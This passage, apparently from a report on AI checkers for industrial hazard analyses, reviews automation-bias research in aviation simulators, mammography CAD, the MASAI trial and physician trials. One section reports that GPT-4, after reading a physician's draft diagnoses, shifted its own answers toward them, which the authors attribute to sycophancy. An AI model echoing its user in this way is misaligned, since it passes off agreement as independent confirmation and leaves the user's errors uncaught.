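3. Most of the time this has no bad consequences, because the automation is right. The person has saved effort at no visible cost, so they check even less next time. Parasuraman and Manzey call this "learned carelessness".
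4. Eventually the automation fails, and the person makes an omission or commission error.
5. A failure that the person notices lowers their trust and makes them check more again. A failure that they don't notice changes nothing.

The second step fits the pilots' false memories, since someone who looks at a display without taking it in may later remember seeing what they expected. The third step helps explain why experts are affected too, and why Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. People who practice with a system that nearly always works mostly learn that checking is unnecessary.

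Skitka's result is compatible with the review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. Students who learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives, about a third fewer than students who had the ordinary training.

### Does the bias need several tasks at once?

If divided attention causes the problem, people with only one task, such as an engineer reading comments at a desk, should be fairly safe. Monitoring experiments offer evidence for this. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people became poor at noticing failures of an automated engine monitor when they also had to fly and manage fuel, but noticed them efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

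Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared human factors studies with health care studies and came to a different conclusion. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis instead of monitoring a display and the automation's output was difficult to verify. A student in the simulator could verify a directive by glancing at one gauge, whereas a clinician may have to consider a patient's history, test results and other drugs before knowing whether advice is right.

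Lyell and Coiera attribute the bias to cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision demands. Several simultaneous tasks can increase this load, but so can one hard task. Their evidence is limited because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested the idea more directly and did not support it. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made people rely more on a prescribing system's alerts. The interruptions may have been too mild, since half-finished orders stayed on the screen and reminded people where they had stopped.

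It therefore seems fairly clear that automation bias can occur without multitasking, but less clear that cognitive load causes it. Difficulty of verification is a plausible alternative cause, and a much larger recent experiment gives some idea of how much it matters.

### When correcting the machine takes effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. For each table, workers saw a value that supposedly came from an AI and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong value.

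Half of the workers only had to mark a value as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right one, which made disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. As the researchers had predicted, the second group made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. But they also changed fewer values that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and the requirement made no difference to accuracy in a regression that adjusted for differences between the workers.

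The extra work made people accept more suggestions, both correct and wrong. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many suggestions are wrong and on which mistakes matter most. In a hazard assessment, the accuracy score could stay the same even if a needed safeguard was lost.

The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work did. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's value was right, but workers needed to know two ways to count emissions from electricity to see this, and only 21% of answers were correct. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so these figures don't show how many wrong answers were due to automation bias. Many workers probably didn't know the rules well enough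 to answer correctly on their own.

Workers who saw three wrong values at the start treated the later ones much like workers who had seen three right ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a few failures make people more vigilant, although nobody told the workers which values had been wrong. Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Their scepticism helped here because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. They also rejected more of the correct values, so they might do worse with a checker that was usually right.

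Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in the second *International AI Safety Report* and note that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

### Experts and lay participants

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that mismatches between participants and tasks explain much of the disagreement about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The latter four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the studies that did find the bias, five used workers from Amazon's online labour market on tasks in which they had no stake, and two gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. Three more tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

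Those groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the count contains a mistake. The comparison is also indirect. The studies with lay participants often asked them to predict the future, for example whether a criminal would reoffend. Prediction is harder than judging something that has already happened, and that difficulty alone may increase reliance on advice. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give experts and lay people the same task and the same advice.

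Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are affected, but not that they are affected as much as everyone else, so the survey doesn't contradict them. Its pattern suggests that error rates from students and online workers probably overestimate how often a safety engineer would accept a wrong suggestion about a familiar plant. The professional pilots are a reason for caution, since they were experts doing something close to their job and still made these errors.

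### What carries over to written assessments

An engineer reviewing comments on a draft doesn't have to follow a moving target or watch a gauge that resets after ten seconds, so errors caused by divided attention should be less common, at least when the engineer isn't rushing. A long list of comments could bring back some of the pressure. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people who search through text or images get tired and may then look only at what the AI has highlighted.

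Checking is much harder for the engineer than it was for the students, who could look at a gauge they knew was right. To check the suggestion about deleting the low-flow switch, the engineer has to find the current drawing and notice that the bypass is gone, and drawings can be out of date. If Lyell and Coiera are right, slow, self-paced work offers little protection against automation bias when each check is this demanding.

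Engineers also get less feedback. If an engineer wrongly deletes the switch, nothing happens until somebody closes the valve while the pump is running, which may be years later. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people keep checking too little as long as their mistakes have no visible consequences.

Commission errors carry over to second-pass checks more directly than omission errors. The students missed events because the aid ran constantly and they had stopped watching the gauges. In a second-pass check, the engineer has already searched for hazards without the checker. The engineer could still search less carefully because a check was coming, or skip a final look, as in the example of the covered vent. But once the comments arrive, the engineer has to decide whether to verify them, much as a student did with a directive on the screen.

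The design of the review form could affect that decision. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, disagreeing with the machine took more work. The same is true of a form that lets engineers accept a deletion with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it. When the machine suggests adding a missing hazard, accepting takes more work than ignoring the comment, because engineers have to write a new row with causes, consequences and safeguards. Requiring a short reason whether engineers accept or reject a comment would reduce the difference in effort, though nobody seems to have tested this with hazard analyses.

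Skitka's engine scenario also suggests putting the evidence next to the comment, so that the engineer doesn't have to find it. For the low-flow switch, this would mean showing the relevant part of the current drawing beside the claim that there is a bypass.

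## Computer second readers in mammography

American radiologists have been able to use computer-aided detection (CAD) in breast screening since 1998. The software analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks any area it finds suspicious. Each mark is an automated comment with its evidence attached, since the radiologist only has to look at the spot to check it. Cancer registries later show which women had the disease, so researchers can score a reading as right or wrong, which they can't do with a hazard analysis.

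### The second-reader procedure

Early CAD was meant to work as a second-pass check:

1. The radiologist reads the images without marks and decides what looks suspicious.
2. The radiologist switches on the computer's marks.
3. The radiologist looks again at the marked areas and adds any finding that now seems to need follow-up.

The radiologist must not withdraw a finding from the first reading just because the computer left it unmarked, since CAD misses some cancers.

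If radiologists follow the rule, the marks can only add findings. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for more tests, therefore can't fall, and specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, can't rise. The maker of ImageChecker, an early CAD product, made a similar claim in its labelling, which stated that the device did not increase the potential for missed lesions when used as labelled (quoted in Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*).

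This reasoning assumes that the first reading is as careful as it would be without CAD. A radiologist who expects the marks might search less thoroughly, and a rule about withdrawing findings does not prevent that.

### Results in American clinics

CAD spread quickly once Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

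Records from 43 facilities in three states cover the first years of this change, 1998 to 2002, and include 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time and read 31,186 mammograms with it. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| | Seven facilities, before and after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without and with CAD |
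|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | 87.3% → 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% → 13.2% | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, but radiologists found almost no additional cancers. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. In the later data, none of the four differences in the table was statistically significant.

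CAD seems to have caused fewer extra recalls as it became routine. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, in which the recall rate at facilities that adopted CAD rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity again did not change. Perhaps radiologists learned to ignore most of the CAD marks.

Most worryingly, Lehman and colleagues found that 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it had a sensitivity of 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. CAD should not lower sensitivity if the first reading stays the same and nobody withdraws a finding. So either these radiologists searched less carefully with CAD, or they dropped findings that it had not marked, or they used it on harder images. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and a few other factors but could not rule out the last explanation, and they urge caution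 about a result from a subgroup. Most of these radiologists used CAD for nearly all their readings, so the comparison included only 45,990 mammograms read without it.

CAD also changed which cancers radiologists found. With it, they detected 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it. Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early, often slow-growing cancer confined to the milk ducts. It tends to show up as specks of calcium, which the software marks well. The detection rate for invasive cancer didn't improve. A checker of hazard analyses could similarly lead to drafts that include more of the hazards it finds easily, whether or not those matter most.

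### Why the reader tests were misleading

CAD had looked much better in tests. Some early laboratory studies measured only how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. They did not include the radiologist's decision about which marks to believe.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. Thirty-one of the cases were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after radiologists called a mammogram normal. The radiologists identified 32.2% of the cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it. With CAD, all 19 also recalled more women, and the recall rate among women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

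Anyone can find more cancers by recalling more women. A statistic called d′ ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell two groups apart from mere readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(share of healthy women recalled)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. In this test, d′ was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. CAD made the radiologists more likely to recall women but barely better at telling which ones had cancer. At the seven American facilities, d′ also barely changed, from 2.15 before CAD to 2.13 after. Looking at sensitivity alone was a mistake because it made the results from the test and the clinics seem more different than they were.

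An analysis of all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between patients and radiologists, was even less favourable to CAD. Overall accuracy was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1.

Test sets also contain far more cancer than a clinic sees. In the test with 19 radiologists, CAD placed 340 marks and marked 16 of the cancers, or about 21 marks for each cancer marked. In American screening, about five in 1,000 mammograms are from women with cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites evaluations in which ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers and placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. At those rates, it would place about 2,060 marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women, or roughly 460 for each cancer marked.

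Even without CAD, radiologists would have found most of the cancers it marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, which is likely to cause alert fatigue.

Hazard analysis is more favourable than mammography in this respect, because a draft often has several gaps. Even the language models that wrote HAZOP worksheets made fewer than five wrong suggestions for each right one, although each suggestion takes longer to check than a mark on a mammogram.

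Some clinical studies used "sequential reading", in which the radiologist records a judgement without CAD and then immediately records another with it. This shows exactly what the CAD marks changed, but it can't show whether expecting them made the first reading careless, because the radiologist expected them during both readings. This is another reason for a trial with engineers to include a comparison group.

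CAD did better as a substitute for the second reader. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram independently. A randomised British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared this with one reader using CAD. According to the review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, the single reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. The trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it doesn't show how much the software contributed. All the readers had at least six years' experience and might have done nearly as well without CAD.

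### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton approached CAD as reliability engineers would, treating the reader and the software as two parts of one system. They wanted to know how often the reader fails when the software has failed. An earlier British trial of ImageChecker included too few software failures to measure this. Its 50 readers had each read 180 cases with and without CAD, but the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers.

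Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed, either by placing no marks or by marking the wrong places. They kept the set as similar as they could to those in the earlier trial so that readers wouldn't notice how much worse the software was performing. Twenty readers from that trial read the new set with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers.

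To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers review the same cases without CAD. These readers did significantly better, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, but the groups had similar experience and qualifications.

*Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, in Patient Care, describes another reader study that found the same pattern. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors found 83.1% with CAD and 82.7% without it. Of those it didn't mark, they found 30.1% with CAD and 37.4% without it. On these figures, CAD would have to mark about 95% of cancers before its gains made up for its losses.

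These are omission errors, and readers may have made them because they took a lack of marks as a sign that the case was healthy. The software marked something on 73% of the healthy cases in the set that Alberdi and colleagues used, so a case with no marks was unusual. An engineer who usually gets ten comments on a draft could likewise take a lack of comments as a sign that the draft is sound.

The readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's output. The marks were on a paper printout supplied with the films, so the order of work depended on the readers following this instruction. Software can enforce the order by hiding its comments until the expert has saved a judgement. This may help, since people in a laboratory search task missed fewer targets when they had to search before the marks appeared, but it can't ensure that the first search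 is careful.

The rule against withdrawing findings also applies to hazard assessments, where an engineer should never delete a hazard or a safeguard because the checker did not comment on it. Unlike CAD, a language model can also produce an argument for a deletion. In the earlier example, the checker proposed deleting the low-flow switch because of a bypass pipe that no longer existed. A strict version of the rule would forbid all such deletions, but some incorrect entries would then remain. A milder version would allow a deletion only if the engineer has found evidence for it independently of the checker, such as a current drawing.

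### Help for some readers, harm for others

The British trial of 50 readers had found no significant average effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity, and no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data in more detail. They gave each cancer a difficulty score, *d*, which is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They also gave each reader a score for discriminating ability:

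*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader with ability *s* would recall a cancer of difficulty *d*, once with CAD and once without:

effect of CAD = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

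This is a net figure, so an average near zero can hide changes in both directions.

For the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016, equivalent to less than one extra cancer detected per reader. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 0.145, equivalent to about two fewer cancers detected per reader.

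The software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly, and its mistakes tended to coincide with those of the readers. Povyakalo and colleagues compare CAD to a backup system in engineering, which works best when it fails in different circumstances from the main system. The strongest readers could often detect the cancers that CAD and other readers missed, so they had the most to lose from the software's mistakes.

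The result is only suggestive. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the boundaries between groups after looking at the data. The evidence of harm comes from six readers and 15 cancers. The readers who did best without CAD may also have been partly lucky, in which case they would probably have done worse on another reading, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because discriminating ability was not significantly related to sensitivity without CAD. But the p-value was 0.08, which does little to rule out a relationship with only 50 readers.

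Anyone testing an automated checker on engineers should analyze the results of the most skilled ones separately. A tool that helps junior staff find common hazards could also lead a senior engineer to dismiss an unusual one, and an average across all the engineers would hide both effects.

### Wrong AI ratings shown during reading

CAD from the 1990s and 2000s only marked places to look. Newer AI can also rate the whole case, which gives the radiologist a verdict to agree or disagree with. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how such verdicts influence radiologists. Inside Precision Medicine describes the experiment as the first to directly examine how AI affects mammogram readings by radiologists at every level of experience.

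Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale, which includes categories from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". With each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen these categories and made 12 of them wrong.

When the AI's category was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The two sets of figures come from different mammograms, so they don't show exactly how the same radiologists would have done on the same images without AI.

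The radiologists could see the AI's category while reading, before they had committed to a judgement. The experiment therefore shows the danger of seeing a verdict early, but it can't show how well a second-pass check would protect against it. The closest equivalent in a hazard assessment would be a form with the severity and likelihood already filled in.

### MASAI and the success of AI triage

Deep-learning software has since done much better in practice than CAD. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final numbers of 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

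In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram before any radiologist read it. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

The results came out in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the interim safety analysis, based on the first 80,033 participants, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

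*The Lancet* published the trial's final analysis, on interval cancers, in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. That is about 82 women against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, within a margin set in advance. Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

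AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. The European position paper takes the more hopeful view that they were cancers caught earlier, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes.

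MASAI is good evidence for AI in breast screening, but it did not test a second-pass check. The software ran first, determined how many people would read each mammogram, and supported them while they read. Part of the benefit may come from giving the riskiest cases two readers and telling those readers that the cases were risky. Nobody in the AI group had to commit to an unaided judgement and then revise it, so the trial can't show what revision would have added. For hazard assessments, MASAI better supports using software to choose which documents need a second engineer.

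England launched an even larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### AI that acts after the human reading

A few newer projects are closer to a second-pass check. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader. Any case with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to ordinary double reading. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, introduces a French study that used AI as a "safety-net reader" for mammograms already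 classified as normal or benign.

With early CAD, the radiologist who had just called an image normal decided alone whether to act on the software's mark. In ScreenTrustCAD, flagged cases went to a conference instead. A hazard review could copy this by sending the checker's most serious comments to a second engineer rather than to the author, who is anchored on the draft.

Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested MRI as a follow-up for women whose mammograms were negative but whom the AI rated as high risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. The scan adds evidence that a second look at the mammogram could not provide. For an engineer, the equivalent would be walking round the drum, which might reveal the covered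 vent.

### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Standard AI tools score the likelihood of cancer but don't indicate how reliable that score is. At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, researchers presented a system that rates its own predictions as reliable positives, reliable negatives or uncertain. For uncertain cases, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

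Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 61.7% for unassisted reading, 73.3% with standard AI, and 93% or 95% with the three zones (the article contains both figures). The negative predictive value, the share of "normal" readings that were right, was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6%, respectively. Specificity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between AI-assisted and unassisted reading.

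These impressive numbers come from the same kind of test in which CAD looked good. In ordinary screening, about five women in 1,000 have cancer, so calling every mammogram normal would give a negative predictive value of 99.5%. A value of 66.4% means that the test contained a very high proportion of cancers. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says that larger studies and more diverse screening populations are needed.

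The idea would be useful for hazard assessments if a checker could reliably identify the cases it was not equipped to judge. Any comment about the bypass pipe would belong in the uncertain zone if the checker had no access to current drawings. The approach does little to catch hazards that both the expert and the checker miss, such as the covered vent.

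## Trials in which physicians answer before or after seeing AI advice

The radiologists in Thomas Dratsch's experiment saw the AI's assessment before forming their own. Asking physicians for a written answer first gives them a position to defend when the AI's answer differs, and lets researchers compare their first and final answers.

Several trials outside mammography have compared the two orders or recorded an unaided answer as a baseline. Their results conflict, partly because the AI was better than the physicians in some trials and worse in others.

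### Cognitive forcing

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First*, it can reduce reliance on wrong advice but often makes the software less pleasant to use. Ghosh and colleagues add that the most effective steps were often the ones users found frustrating.

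A year later, Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in medical imaging and found an anchoring effect when radiologists saw the AI's findings before making their own assessment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes more recent research with a similar result. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with a language model's explanation.

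Deferring to AI advice improves a physician's answer when the advice is right, so more deference doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy. A trial therefore has to measure accuracy as well as agreement with the AI.

### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, answer before or after seeing AI advice. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4's training data could not have contained them.

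Physicians in the AI-second arm worked in this order:

1. They answered the case with their usual resources, such as Google or PubMed.
2. They pasted the case and their answers into a version of GPT-4 with a special prompt.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, then listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.
4. They kept or revised their answers.

Physicians in the AI-first arm pasted only the case into the AI and could read its analysis before answering. Two physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where each set came from. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

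| | Physicians | Sets of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-second arm, before seeing the AI | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI-second arm, after seeing the AI | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first arm | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

The trial had no separate control group. Its baseline of 75% comes from the AI-second arm's own first answers, so the rise to 82% includes anything the physicians would have gained by rereading their work. They might also have tried less hard at first because they knew the AI would follow. There is no sign of this, since physicians who answered the same cases without AI in an earlier trial had a median score of 74%.

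Whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI advice made no significant difference to the overall score. The AI-first arm scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first arm scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

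That result favours seeing the AI's advice first only when the AI outperforms the people using it. Here the AI scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians, so any procedure that made them defer to it more would tend to raise their scores. The same deference to a checker like the models that wrote HAZOP worksheets would make hazard assessments worse, because most of the scenarios those models wrote were invalid.

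The AI-second arm is the closest thing in these trials to a second-pass check, and its before-and-after scores are encouraging. Physicians could earn up to four points per case for the final diagnosis and next steps. Their net score rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13, so they gained about eight points for each one they lost.

Also, six of the 43 physicians in the AI-second arm departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. An order of work that depends on instructions is easy to break, as with the paper printouts in the mammography study.

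### The AI's answer moved towards the physician's draft

The prompt told GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues compared 29 sets of physicians' first answers from the AI-second arm with the AI's analyses in both arms. The AI in the AI-first arm received no physician's answers, so its analyses show how much overlap to expect from the case alone.

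All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 14 of 29 AI-second cases (48%), but in only one of 29 AI-first cases (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample came from only two of the six medical cases, and another language model judged which items matched, but the gap in diagnoses is still large.

Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. One cause is training that rewards the answers people prefer, which tend to be the ones that agree with them. An AI that has read the draft is then less likely to add something the physician had not considered, which may partly explain why the AI-second arm did worse on diagnoses and next steps.

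This is a serious problem for hazard assessments. An engineer who gets back a list containing most of the hazards in the draft may take it as independent confirmation, even though the checker has partly copied the draft. A checker that follows the engineer's reasoning is also more likely to miss the same hazards the engineer missed, such as a covered vent.

A possible remedy is to run the checker twice. The first run would produce a list from the drawings alone, and the second would compare that list with the engineer's draft. The engineer would still write first, but the draft could not influence the checker's list. Generating a HAZOP worksheet costs little, so the extra run would be cheap. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

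### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

GPT-4 was good at these cases throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI starts well and then deteriorates. They had 48 participants classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They refer to all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

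Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The others listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence, and could then change the answer after seeing the AI's. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last block. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

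Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings can't explain the drop, because the unaided first answers did not get significantly worse. In the first block, participants with AI support were less accurate than the AI. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people answering without it. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

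In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the group that answered first to resist the bad advice better.

The last block was an unusually clear test for people who answered first, because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong. The AI therefore disagreed only with correct first answers, so every switch to its answer was a negative consultation, meaning a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Writing down an answer first evidently did not always prevent these switches.

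A loss of confidence may explain this. People's confidence in their first answers fell, although the answers were as accurate as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes. Answering first could make this worse by turning a vague doubt into a recorded disagreement. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the group that answered first had to make 80 judgements instead of 40.

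Chance could also explain the gap of 12.5 points. A block had ten recordings, so the gap amounts to 1.25 recordings per person, and scores within each group varied widely (standard deviations of 27 and 23 points). These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the gap that runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. Schlicker and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.037) for the pattern over all four blocks. Averaged over the blocks, the two groups hardly differed (p = 0.72), so the group that answered first was probably slightly ahead earlier.

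With 24 people in each group, a direct comparison in the last block could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so the experiment is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence that answering first gives little protection when people believe a failing AI is excellent. A company could create the same situation by advertising a hazard checker's accuracy when introducing it.

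### Thinking first or just waiting

How much thought goes into the first answer may be what matters. Clicking "normal" or "abnormal" takes less thought than writing an argument. Su and colleagues had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. In one condition, a chatbot would discuss the essay but would not write any of it until the draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. In another, the chatbot started writing after the same delay, regardless of what the person had done by then.

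Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-generated passages, four of them flawed, without help. People who had earlier had to develop a position finished faster than those who had only waited. They were about as good at finding the flawed passages and better at identifying the kind of error in each. Thinking first therefore seems to help more than waiting alone, but the main benefit was speed. The researchers recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

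A forcing step can also come later, when the person is deciding whether to accept the AI's output. In an experiment with 214 people, Ghosh and colleagues showed users short questions about an AI's plan for a writing task before they could accept the result. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Users thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less, and asking both kinds may have been counterproductive.

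Hazard reviews could easily include the question about assumptions too. In the pump example, the suggestion to delete the low-flow switch assumes that there is a bypass pipe. An engineer who has to write down that assumption knows to look for the pipe on the drawing.

### Tumour estimates made two weeks apart

A pathology experiment reports, at least roughly, how often people abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one, which the heart-sound study does not. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the estimates two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling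 and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same data at greater length.

On average, the AI helped experts, reducing their typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown.

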